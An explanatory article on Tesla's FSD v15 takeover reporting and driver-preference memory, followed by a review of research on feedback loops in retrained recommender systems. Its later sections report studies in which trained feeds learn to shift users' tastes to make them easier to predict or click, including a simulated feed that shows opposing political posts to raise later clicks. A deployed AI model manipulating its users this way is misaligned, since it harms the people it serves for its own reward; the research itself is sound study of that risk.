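Tesla releases new software in stages. Version 15 went to members of its Early Access Program on 21 November 2026, with a wide release planned for December. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) also reports that two independent fleet trackers had found the first build only on Model Ys with Tesla's newer AI4 computer. Two early users said their cars had tried to park in a disabled bay, the kind of error a small first release can expose quickly.

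Crashes are much harder to assess this way. Tesla reports one major collision for every 6,006,200 miles driven with FSD engaged, a figure that nobody has independently audited. If 1,000 early users each drove 30 miles a day on FSD, they would need about 200 days to cover that distance. A few weeks of early access therefore can't establish whether crashes have become rarer. Phil Duan, who works on self-driving at Tesla, has said that the difference between versions 14 and 15 is hard to notice on any single drive and shows up only over millions of miles.

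Different cars in the fleet may also run different models. Tesla's older computers cannot run the full version 14, so the company used distillation, which trains a smaller network to reproduce a larger one's behaviour. Early accounts put the smaller network at about 15% of the original size (Teslarati, *Tesla's two defunct flagship models are getting a big upgrade*, 2026). Model 3 and Model Y cars with the old computer began receiving it in late June, but owners of older Model S and Model X cars were still waiting in September. Some drivers with it reported large gains over their previous software, while others described new hesitation or braking for no apparent reason.

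### The takeover menu

A recording shows what a driver did but not why. In spring 2026, Tesla began to require drivers to explain why they had intervened. The first menu in version 14.3.2 offered Preference, Comfort, Critical and Other, and a revision a few days later replaced Other with Navigation, according to Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026). Drivers could also record a voice note.

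Drivers had previously been able to ignore a small feedback box until it disappeared. Tesla's new menu stayed on the screen until they answered, and at first it covered the climate controls and gear selector, as ClubAlfa complained in *Now your Tesla screen won’t shut up until you give it feedback*. Drivers therefore had to deal with the menu just after they had resumed control, possibly in an emergency. Tesla soon made it smaller. Some drivers found that pressing the microphone button twice sent an empty voice note and cleared the screen.

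By June the options were Navigation, Parking, Critical and Other, and Tesla had closed the microphone shortcut by making each voice note last at least three seconds. Infobae also repeated a claim by the website Not a Tesla App that the answers directly influenced which features Tesla developed first. Musk said around this time that parking problems were the main reason for takeovers. Parking is a sensible target if the aim is to reduce takeovers, but counting them gives a clumsy parking attempt the same weight as a near collision.

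Version 15 removed the menu in November. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) does not establish whether Tesla was responding to complaints or no longer needed the answers.

### What a takeover means

A Teslarati writer said in a spring article that he sometimes takes over from FSD to back into a parking space near home, because he needs to charge the car. At the time, FSD didn't let drivers choose which way to face when parking. He usually labelled these takeovers "Preference", although he had no complaint about how the car drove. An engineer who read that label literally might change how the car approaches the space, and the writer would still have to take over.

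Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes a similar case from a 25-minute test drive by Sawyer Merritt. The screen showed which parking space FSD had chosen, but tapping a different one did nothing. Merritt switched to manual control, selected the space he wanted and engaged FSD again, and the car parked there. He had taken over only to use the screen, but in the log this might look like a failed parking attempt.

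Engineers can look for the reason in what happened around the takeover:

| Reason for the takeover | What the recordings might show | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Sudden braking or steering near another road user | Correct the shared model |
| Taste | One driver making the same choice in many places | Store a preference for that driver |
| Habit | One driver making the same choice at one address | Store the place and the choice |
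| Missing manoeuvre | The driver doing something the system never attempts | Develop the manoeuvre |

These signs can mislead. For example, an attentive driver may foresee a danger and take over so early that the recording shows only gentle braking. Comparing drivers helps, because if many of them take over at the same junction, the problem is probably in the shared model. But if half of them prefer one lane and half the other, training on all their corrections could produce a compromise that nobody wants.

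Forcing drivers to answer the menu made the labels less reliable, although it should have made the reasons for takeovers clearer. Many owners told Teslarati that the menu annoyed them so much that they chose "Critical" every time. When a category is rare, false answers from a small share of drivers can outnumber the real ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 takeovers were really critical, and all 20 drivers said so. If one in ten of the other 980 drivers also pressed "Critical", the log would contain 118 takeovers labelled "Critical", of which only 17% really were. The menu also did not appear during phone calls, so the answers left out any takeovers that FSD's behaviour caused at those times.

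Some of the 25-fold improvement claimed for version 15 might come from removing false reports, if the earlier figure included drivers' answers from the menu. This would not be a problem if engineers judged the events from recordings instead. Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or given the rate it started from.

### What Tesla had released by December 2026

In June, a Tesla owner wrote that he took over from FSD only to reverse into his garage, which has an awkward ramp at the entrance. Musk replied that a coming version would remember such parking preferences, and also mentioned offices and school drop-off points. In July, a well-known Tesla enthusiast complained that FSD left the fast lane or the high-occupancy lane, which is reserved for cars carrying passengers, and then got stuck in traffic. Musk answered that cars would start to remember drivers' specific interventions and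 match their preferences. At the time, owners had not reported such a feature in the latest build, according to 新浪汽车's *马斯克确认：特斯拉车辆可记住 FSD 个性化驾驶偏好！* (2026).

The second promise, to remember interventions on the road, is much broader. A parking memory could consist of a place and a preferred space. To remember an intervention, the system must also determine which other situations are similar enough for the same correction to apply. Tesla had fulfilled parts of the first promise by early December, but it does not mention a general memory for interventions in its notes for version 15.

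| Feature | Whose behaviour it uses | Position on 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of parking space | The user's own parking history | In version 15, for early users |
| Slowing for speed cameras | The driver's cancellations in that car | In version 15, for early users |
| Routes near the start and end of a trip | Tesla's fleet | In version 15, for early users |
| Driving style learned from specific interventions | The individual driver | Promised, but absent from the release notes |

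IT之家's *特斯拉 FSD v15 泊车功能将升级，有望支持自选车位* reported on 2 December that drivers still could not select a particular parking space while FSD was active. Duan had said the day before that the next update would bring further parking improvements. Musk had told another owner that version 15 should fix FSD's refusal to use the high-occupancy lane. That sounds like a fix for everyone, although a similar complaint had prompted his promise of personal memory.

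The speed-camera feature is the simplest example of driver memory. FSD slows when it detects a camera, and the driver can cancel this by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile. After two cancellations at the same camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows there. The driver can delete the entry from a list of saved locations. The release notes describe the car as saving the location, but they don't explain whether Tesla also keeps a copy.

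It is less clear where the rest of the learning happens. In July, 赵 (2026) wrote in *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了！马斯克剧透智驾新进展，正个性化学习车主驾驶偏好* that Tesla had not disclosed whether the promised memory would learn in the car or in the cloud, or whether drivers sharing a car would each have their own preferences. The notes for version 15 do not include either detail. Training a route model on the whole fleet's choices requires combining data from many cars, so it almost certainly happens centrally. A parking history could be stored in the car, in the user's Tesla account or both.

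### Personal style within safety limits

Drivers can already choose how assertively FSD drives. With Speed Profiles, the system sets the car's speed based on the selected profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.15.6*. A selected profile is easy to understand and to change back, but a learned style would spare drivers from adjusting the settings and might vary by situation, such as quick lane changes on motorways and gentle braking in town.

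智能车参考's *特斯拉FSD新能力曝光* describes two ways to learn a driver's style. Driver modelling summarises a person's steering, braking, acceleration, lane changes and following distance as a list of numbers, much like a viewer's embedding in a recommendation engine, which the planning system takes as input. Preference learning instead compares the options in a particular situation. For example, the car might record whether the driver tends to overtake a slow lorry early or stay in lane. Preference learning is closer to what Musk promised, because a takeover shows both the system's choice and the driver's alternative.

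智能车参考 guesses that Tesla will keep one shared driving model and add a small layer of personal preferences. A separate model for every driver would be expensive and harder to update. In the proposed design, the shared model determines which manoeuvres are safe, and the personal layer chooses only among those.

A small example shows why that order matters. The shared model scores three plans for a car in the fast lane: 1.0 for leaving the lane early, 0.8 for staying with a safe gap, and 0.9 for tailgating, because it saves time. Each time the driver takes over to return to the fast lane, the personal layer adds 0.1 to both plans that stay in it. After three takeovers, staying with a safe gap scores 1.1, which is higher than leaving early. But tailgating scores 1.2 and would be chosen, although the driver asked only to stay in the lane.

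A required minimum gap would rule out the tailgating plan before the system compared scores. Subtracting points for close following would protect people less well, because a driver who kept pressing the accelerator to close the gap could cancel the penalty. Five further bonuses of 0.1 for close following would offset a penalty of 0.5. The minimum must also depend on conditions, since a gap that is adequate on a dry road may be too short in rain.

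智能车参考 warns that a personal system must not learn a driver's taste for speeding or dangerous lane changes. But FSD's ordinary driving does not always stay within the law. In July, Fred Lambert, an editor at the car news site Electrek, got a speeding ticket while FSD was driving in its standard mode at 78 km/h on a road with a limit of 50, according to IT之家's *FSD超速被交警拦下开罚单，车主抱怨特斯拉删功能* (2026). Tesla had announced no personal memory that could explain the speeding. If the shared system treats the posted limit as one consideration among several, a preference layer could learn to speed while staying within what the shared system allows.

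The camera feature already comes close to this problem. A car that always kept to the speed limit would have little reason to slow down for cameras. If a driver cancels the slowdown twice, the car stops slowing down at that location. The effect is narrow and easy to reverse, but a stored preference can already stop a car from slowing down. Version 15 also monitors drivers' attention less strictly when they choose a faster profile.

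There is still a reasonable case for personal memory, because one shared setting cannot satisfy drivers who want opposite things, and fewer repeated takeovers would make supervision less tiring. Parking is a good place to start, because the car moves slowly and a bad choice of space is usually only a nuisance. Following distance and speed affect people outside the car, so a maker would need to test the whole range of styles the memory could produce. Five preferences with three levels each would give 243 combinations.

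## What mathematical models of feedback loops show

Companies describe how they turn user behaviour into a new model, but they rarely follow the loop through many rounds. Mathematicians can do this by replacing the users with a rule for how people respond to each possible model. They calculate which model training would produce from those responses, then repeat the process with the new model. The results are exact for the chosen rule, but they apply to real systems only as far as the rule describes how people behave.

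*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides the main framework. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers down other roads. A feed prominently displays a video predicted to attract viewers, so more people watch it. In this framework, deploying a model with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ), whereas standard theory assumes that all the data come from one fixed distribution. Each round of retraining fits the next model to the data that the current one produced.

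### A retraining example

Suppose a feed predicts how many minutes the average viewer will spend on a video. The video's own appeal is worth 0.4 minutes, and the position it gets because of the prediction adds half the predicted time:

average response = 0.4 + 0.5 × current prediction

If the first prediction is 0 minutes, viewers watch for 0.4 minutes, and the retrained model predicts 0.4. The video then gets a better position, so viewers watch for 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 minutes. The next predictions are 0.7 and 0.75, and the gap to 0.8 halves each time. At 0.8, the watch time equals the prediction, so retraining no longer changes the prediction.

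The model is then perfectly accurate, even though half of the watch time is due to the video's position. Accuracy on logged data therefore doesn't prove that a model has measured what people like.

The factor of 0.5 is the strength of the loop. Other factors give very different results:

| Factor | Predictions after a start at 0 | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 | Settles at 0.8 |
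| 0.9 | 0.4, 0.76, 1.08, 1.38 | Settles at 4 |
| 1 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 | Rises by 0.4 every round |
| 1.5 | 0.4, 1, 1.9, 3.25 | Rises faster and faster |
| −0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.25 | Settles at about 0.27 |
| −1.5 | 0.4, −0.2, 0.7, −0.65 | Swings more and more widely |

When the factor exceeds 1, a change in the prediction causes a larger change in the response, so the predictions change by more each time. In a real feed, the growth would stop once the video had the top position or viewers were watching to the end. A negative factor means that the prediction shifts the response in the opposite direction, as a forecast of heavy traffic can by leading drivers to avoid the road.

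*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that retraining settles more slowly as the factor approaches 1. In the example, retraining takes seven rounds to come within 1% of the final value at a factor of 0.5, and 44 at 0.9. Those 44 rounds take about six weeks for a feed that retrains every night, but 11 years for a car maker that releases a new model every three months, and traffic would change for other reasons in that time. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that retraining reaches the exact stable value only after infinitely many rounds, so in practice engineers stop when the updates become small enough.

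### The condition for convergence

Real models have many parameters, so Perdomo and colleagues replace the single factor with three quantities.

Sensitivity, written ε, limits how much the data change when the model changes. When the model's parameters move by one unit, the distribution of the data may move by at most ε units, measured by the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves.

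Training reduces the loss, a measure of error, by following its slope. Smoothness, β, is an upper limit on how much that slope can change when the parameters or the data move by one unit.

A loss function is γ-strongly convex if it curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a bowl with curvature γ. A slight tilt hardly moves the lowest point of a sharply curved bowl, but it can move the lowest point of a nearly flat one a long way.

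Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the video example, the squared error has β = γ = 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The example meets it because ε is the factor of 0.5.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail if any one of these requirements is missing. One of their counterexamples applies to a road where every driver follows the same navigation app. If the app predicts congestion of 0.5 or more, everyone avoids the road and congestion is 0. If it predicts less, everyone takes the road and congestion is 1. An app that retrains on the latest round will alternate between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

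Feeds contain similar switches, because a tiny change in a score can move a video into or out of the few places that people see. Strong convexity is also hard to satisfy. Two of the most common losses for simple models lack it unless engineers add a penalty on large parameters, and neural networks generally lack it too. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This makes the framework more realistic because viewers respond to what appears on the screen, and two networks with different weights can produce the same feed.

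### A stable model may not be the best one

A stable model fits the data it produces. The best model, in this theory, is the one with the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it produces.

An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference between a stable model and the best one. Suppose 60% of viewers would finish a video if predictions had no influence, and a prediction shifts that rate by a quarter of the prediction's distance from 50%. The stable model predicts 63.3%, and 63.3% of viewers finish. The best model, which has the lowest average squared error, predicts 70%, although only 65% finish. Its error is 0.230, compared with 0.232 for the stable model, because pushing the rate further from 50% makes each viewer's behaviour less uncertain.

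"Best" here refers only to prediction error. A viewer gains nothing from becoming easier to predict. Researchers have used simulated users to study whether training rewards a system for making people easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best models lie close together when a model's influence on its data is weak and the loss is strongly convex. Without such conditions, they can be far apart. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites earlier constructions in which a stable model has the highest loss of any model. So when a system stops changing, that is weak evidence that it works well.

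### Results from 2026 on stronger loops

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a stable model can become intractable once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. In the worst case, it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player would change alone, in a general game. With any retraining method, the number of rounds needed may then grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

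Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. Their result applies to no-regret algorithms, whose average loss eventually becomes no worse than that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. If a company picks at random from all the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is approximately stable however people respond, and the approximation improves with more rounds.

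For many simple losses, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest round is a no-regret algorithm. On the road with the navigation app, the predictions become 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, approaching 0.5. This is a reason to keep old data, but the drivers are no better off, because the road still alternates between empty and full. Each small movement around 0.5 sends everyone the other way. The no-regret guarantee means only that no single fixed prediction would have fitted the record better. It also usually requires convex losses, so it does not automatically cover neural networks.

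The same proof covers several companies whose models affect one another, such as competing navigation apps. An earlier result required the squares of their factors to add up to less than 1. Three companies with factors of 0.5 would meet that requirement, but four would not. Farina and Perdomo need no such limit if every company uses a no-regret algorithm. They also account for people responding to the whole history of models, as someone's taste in music may reflect years of playlists.

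*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) makes stronger assumptions about people and reaches a more specific result. In its model, part of each response comes from a stable signal that does not depend on the model's predictions, such as a video's quality, and the rest is proportional to the prediction, as in the worked example. With a penalty δ on large predictions, retraining converges whenever the absolute value of the proportionality factor is below 1 + δ. With a factor of 1.5 and a penalty of 1, the predictions rise through 0.2, 0.35 and 0.46 towards 0.8 instead of growing without limit.

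Viewers would then watch for 1.6 minutes, twice the prediction, so the penalty makes the prediction too low. But the prediction for a video with half the appeal would settle at 0.4 minutes, so the two videos would still be ranked correctly. For systems that only need a ranking, Hardt also proves that rescaling all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round recovers the order by quality, however strong the positive feedback. In his example, a click depends 90% on display position and 10% on quality, and repeated retraining still ends up ranking items by quality.

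This is reassuring only if position helps every video equally. Hardt's formulas also allow the factor to vary between videos, in which case a less valuable video can rank higher. A video worth 0.4 minutes with a factor of 0.5 settles at 0.8 minutes. A video worth 0.3 minutes with a factor of 0.7, perhaps because its opening image attracts more attention in a good position, settles at 1.0. The theorem also requires every video to keep some chance of being shown, which a feed without exploration does not guarantee.

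### When interest and exposure reinforce each other

In the video example, the viewer's taste stays the same and only the position changes how long she watches. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models tastes that change. It represents a person's interest in an item as a number that determines the chance of a click. An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance, and an interest of 1 gives 73%. The interest rises by a small step after a click and falls by the same amount if the person sees the item and does not click.

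With a step of 0.01, someone whose interest in an item is 1 gains about 0.005 on average each time she sees it, because she clicks more often than not. Someone who starts at −1 loses the same amount. Interest leads to clicks, which increase interest further, and a feed that follows clicks shows the item more often.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started. Interest has no upper or lower limit in their model, and an interest of 5 already means a 99.3% chance of a click. Interest will move arbitrarily far at least from time to time if, above some threshold, it always has a chance of rising further and, below it, a chance of falling further. If the steps are also limited in size, and interest at both extremes moves outward on average by at least some fixed amount, it goes to one extreme and stays there.

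These theorems concern an item that the feed shows again and again without end. In that case the feed can only affect how fast the interest degenerates. The outcome depends on the person, and a simple version of the model makes the crux clear:

next interest = m × current interest + b

This is the same equation as in the retraining example, but here m describes a person. If m is 0.5, perhaps because she tires of things she has seen a lot, her interest settles. If m is above 1, her interest grows exponentially unless it starts exactly at the balance point. Jiang and colleagues proved what follows from each value but did not measure m in anyone.

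They also simulated a feed that chose five items at a time from a pool of 100. With every method except random selection, both the feed and the person's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items. A system with perfect knowledge of the person's current interests caused faster degeneration than two standard exploration methods, UCB and Thompson sampling, which had to learn those interests from clicks.

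Exploration sometimes made degeneration faster. Adding a little noise to the system with perfect knowledge had this effect because it led the system to items that reinforced interest more strongly than its original choices. Larger amounts of noise slowed degeneration.

A growing catalogue can prevent degeneration because the feed can limit how often it shows each item and still fill every slot. In the simulations, UCB and random selection needed only slow growth, from 100 items to 600 over 10,000 steps. Thompson sampling needed the catalogue to grow in proportion to time, reaching about 50,000 items. The two systems with perfect knowledge caused degeneration at every growth rate tested.

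Jiang and colleagues use "item" to mean a category as well as a single clip. Video apps gain new clips quickly enough, but a thousand new football clips do not add a new category. If people become attached to football rather than to a particular clip, a larger catalogue may do little to counter the feedback loop.

The model also treats items and users as independent. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) criticises this assumption because many recommendation engines infer one person's tastes from other people's behaviour. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that nobody can observe interest directly.

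### Noise, forgetting and polarisation

Random variation in people's moods does not necessarily break the feedback loop. *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) proves that if the feed eventually keeps choosing the same items, interest in those items grows without limit, even with added noise that is as likely to raise interest as to lower it. In the paper's simulations, stronger noise slowed the growth but did not stop it, even with selection methods that kept changing the items.

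Forgetting does limit the loop. Suppose that at each step there is a probability q that a person loses the interest she has built up. If the loss is complete, the formula for the limit on her average interest is:

average step × (1/q − 1)

With an average step of 0.005 and a 1% chance of forgetting, the limit is about 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of a click. If the chance of forgetting is 0.1%, the limit is about 5, which corresponds to a 99.3% chance of a click. The theorem rules out endless growth in both cases, but only the first person still has varied tastes in practice. Khritankov and Pilkevich say researchers would have to estimate q from real behaviour.

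Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, study a feed designed as if users' tastes were fixed, when its recommendations actually pull those tastes towards themselves. The random choices of the feed and its users are hard to analyse directly, so the researchers derive smooth equations for their average long-run movement. They find that the feed can still learn what its users prefer under certain conditions, but that feeds that rely more on what already seems to work, and explore less, can polarise users.

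These two findings are compatible. Suppose each recommendation moves a person's taste 1% of the way towards the item shown, and she starts with a 55% preference for football over cooking. If the feed shows her only football, her preference reaches about 84% after 100 recommendations and keeps rising. If one recommendation in five is for cooking, it levels off near 80%. In both cases the feed's estimate of her taste can be accurate, even though the feed helped create that taste.

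### Which assumptions fit feeds and cars

| Work | Assumption about people | Video feed | Fleet of cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perdomo and colleagues | They respond only to the current model, and gradually | Doubtful, since habits last and rankings have sharp cut-offs | Plausible until other drivers learn how the cars behave |
| Farina and Perdomo | Any response, including to past models | Holds | Holds, even with several makers |
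| Hardt | Part of the response is independent of the model, and the rest is proportional to its prediction | Plausible in part, but position may help some videos more | Uncertain, since a car chooses actions as well as making predictions |
| Jiang and colleagues | Exposure strengthens existing likes and dislikes, separately for each item | Plausible for some people, but items are related | No clear equivalent for other road users |
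| Khritankov and Pilkevich | The same, with noise or forgetting | Plausible, but the rate of forgetting is unknown | No clear equivalent for other road users |
| Lankireddy and colleagues | Tastes move towards what the system recommends | Plausible, at an unknown speed | Possible for owners who get used to a driving style |

Cars can still create a loop through the behaviour of other drivers. Suppose a fleet leaves large gaps, and people learn that they can easily cut in. The next model then trains on recordings with more cut-ins. The factor is positive if the model learns to drop back further, which leads to still more cut-ins, and negative if engineers respond by shortening the gap. The direction of the loop depends on the training objective, and none of these theorems determines it.

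The feedback loop in a carmaker's training data could be strong even when the company has a tiny share of the market. A small fleet probably has little effect on traffic across a city, but every recording comes from a road with one of the company's cars on it. The drivers in the recordings are therefore the ones who had a chance to react to the car.

### Measuring the strength of a loop

The theorems show the conditions under which a loop can settle, oscillate or grow without limit. They do not give the factor for any system in service, and its exact value matters even when the convergence condition is met. A factor of 0.5 doubles the effect of a video's own appeal, while a factor of 0.9 multiplies it by ten.

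Hardt shows how to find the factor, in principle, from three successive models. In the worked example, the prediction rises by 0.4 in the first round and by 0.2 in the second, so the factor is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The company could then calculate the stable value of 0.8 without further retraining.

But the method works only if nothing else changes. If a holiday adds 0.1 minutes to everyone's viewing in the second round, the prediction rises by 0.3 instead of 0.2. The estimated factor becomes 0.75, and the calculated stable value doubles to 1.6. Hardt acknowledges that the calculation doesn't isolate the factor when conditions vary over time.

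An A/B test controls for the effect of a holiday, because the holiday affects both groups. A feed could raise a video's predicted watch time by 0.2 minutes for a random half of its viewers. If they watched for 0.1 minutes longer than the others, the immediate factor, which is the change in watch time divided by the change in the prediction, would be 0.5. A short test would miss slower changes in taste. The groups are harder to separate on a road, because the same drivers meet cars running both versions of the software and may treat them alike.

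## What simulations with artificial users show

The theorems about feedback loops need rules simple enough to solve on paper, but simulations can handle more complicated ones. Researchers program artificial users, each with their own tastes, connect them to a recommendation engine, and let the users and the engine respond to each other for many rounds. The researchers can also look up what each user really likes.

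### Retraining on the system's own logs

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates communities of 100 artificial users whose tastes never change. An item's value to a user depends on how well its attributes match her interests, and she can judge about 98% of that value before choosing. In each round she picks one item she has not had before, weighing its value against its place in the list. She will pick the tenth item over the first only if it is worth more than six times as much to her.

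The researchers compared four standard methods, which recommended items by overall popularity, by attributes, by friends' choices, or by embeddings learned from past behaviour. They added random recommendations and an ideal system that knew everyone's true tastes. In one version of the experiment, the system trained once after 50 rounds, and the researchers observed 50 more. In the other, it started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90. (The paper also mentions runs of 1,000 rounds, which fits neither schedule.)

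Chaney and colleagues measured homogenisation, or how much more alike users' choices become. For each pair of similar users, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two users have each chosen ten items and four are the same, the result is 4/16, or 25%. Similar users' choices should overlap somewhat, so they subtracted the overlap that the ideal system produced.

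When the system was trained only once, the overlap between users' choices rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, every method except random recommendation pushed overlap above the ideal level, and it kept rising without a matching gain in value to the users. Users who gained less value tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour, which suggests that the system was steering people with unusual tastes towards other people's choices. Because tastes are fixed in this simulation, only the users' behaviour becomes more alike.

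Comparing a system trained once with one trained repeatedly does not completely isolate the effect of the feedback loop. A system trained once can recommend only items that existed when it was trained, and users never pick the same item twice, so its influence would probably fade anyway as they worked through its best suggestions.

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started with real MovieLens data, about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, a system trained on the ratings and gave everyone a list of films. The simulation then picked films from the lists, with a probability that depended only on each film's rank. It estimated the ratings users would give those films and added the films and ratings to the users' records.

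With all three recommendation methods the researchers tried, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round. Suppose a log contains 900 ratings of films with an average popularity of 100. If the system adds 100 ratings of recommended films with an average popularity of 150, the overall average rises to 105, and the next model learns from that log. The share of the catalogue that the systems recommended to anyone also shrank. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites another simulation in which repeatedly retraining a neural network called LightGCN amplified popularity bias.

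Mansoury and colleagues also compared the mix of genres in each user's record with that user's starting mix. The difference grew over the rounds, more for women than for men. Women had supplied only about a quarter of the ratings, so the recommendations drew mostly on men's histories, and the women's records moved towards the original average for the whole population.

As the researchers point out, the drift is in the system's record of people's tastes, and the tastes themselves may not have changed. An artificial user who disliked action films was also as likely as any other to accept one at the top of her list, so the simulation probably exaggerates how fast the records of real people would drift.

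In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) tried to correct for the loop during training. Their method extends inverse-propensity weighting to systems that retrain repeatedly. Unlike the ordinary method, it can also handle items that a system may not recommend twice. They compared corrected retraining with ordinary retraining and with a model trained on responses to randomly chosen items, so that its own recommendations could not influence its training data.

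The correction made predictions more accurate in two simulated worlds, although learning from random items usually worked even better. In a separate test with 3,000 artificial users, the correction reduced the average squared error from 2.00 to 1.82.

The correction had mixed effects on homogenisation. In a simulated world based on MovieLens data, ordinary retraining made recommendations more alike than learning from random items did, and the correction reduced this effect. In the world designed by Chaney and colleagues, both the correction and learning from random items increased homogenisation. Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback can sometimes reduce homogenisation, and that the type of model and the amount of data can matter more. They tested only one type of model and measured overlap in recommendations, not choices, but their result still weakens the claim that the feedback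 loop itself makes people's choices alike. The evidence on popularity bias is more consistent.

The correction assumes that a user would respond to an item the same way at any time. It can account for what the feed has shown her, but not for how those recommendations have changed her tastes, unless engineers add a model of that change.

### Hidden incentives

A feed can make its predictions more accurate by understanding people better, or by changing people so that they are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training leads a system to change people. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the distribution of a system's inputs that the system itself causes. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a car's collision warning prompts the driver to brake in time and the predicted crash doesn't happen.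 It is a problem when designers want the system only to predict its users, but the system can also score well by changing them.

Suppose showing an article would get fewer clicks today but make its readers more predictable next week. A learner rewarded only for today's clicks gets no reward for that later benefit. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to show the article hidden, because training does not respond to it. An outer process that selects among several learners can make the system respond to this incentive.

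They tested this with a small game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round than cooperating, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. The researchers wanted a learner that considered only the current round, so they counted cooperation as a failure. For a feed, cooperation would mean accepting fewer clicks now to have users who are easier to get clicks from later.

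Ordinary training almost never produced cooperation. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This process tends to copy learners that have been cooperating, because their earlier choices raise their current rewards. With large populations and frequent replacement, cooperation became common, even though each learner's own training still optimized only the current reward.

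Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs without an outer process, even though it considered only the current reward. Because it usually repeated its last choice, its estimates credited cooperation with some of the reward that earlier cooperation had produced. This happened only when the researchers gave it a particular starting memory and first state.

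The same paper describes a simple news feed with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top of the feed always increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers visit more often when the top article interests them. Population-based training made the feed accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred rounds. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

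Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the simulated world. If a learner makes users easier to predict, another learner benefits. Swapping nearly eliminated cooperation in the game, except in some small populations, but it did not noticeably reduce how much the news feed's readers changed. The researchers suggest that the copies of the news feed had become too different for one strategy to suit them all.

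Companies also use outer processes. A company might run two versions of a feed for a month and keep the one that users are watching more at the end. This could select a version that has made its users easier to satisfy, even if both models were trained only on the next click. Knowing a model's training objective is therefore not enough to rule out the incentive.

### User tampering

Reinforcement learning can create the long-term incentive directly, by training a feed to maximise its total reward over many recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a test for whether a system acts on that incentive. The test compares the system with an imagined one, trained the same way in a world where recommendations cannot affect people's preferences. If the two would make different recommendations in some situation, the original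 system is exploiting user tampering. The test distinguishes a strategy of changing people from changes that happen by accident.

In one simulation, a feed shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Posts from the opposite side make users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

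The researchers trained the feed with Q-learning, this time counting future clicks. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, although few users clicked on them. It then returned to left-wing posts, which now attracted more clicks. The feed tampered with every type of user except the centrist.

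A simplified calculation shows why this increases total clicks. If each right-wing post adds five percentage points to the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts, showing the first one loses 0.3 expected clicks (the difference between 40% and 10%) but gains 0.05 on every left-wing post afterwards. Total clicks rise if more than six left-wing posts follow. A feed optimized only for the next click would never show that first right-wing post.

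None of these simulations includes a driver, but training a car over long periods to reduce takeovers might create a similar incentive, since a driver who has stopped paying attention takes over less often.

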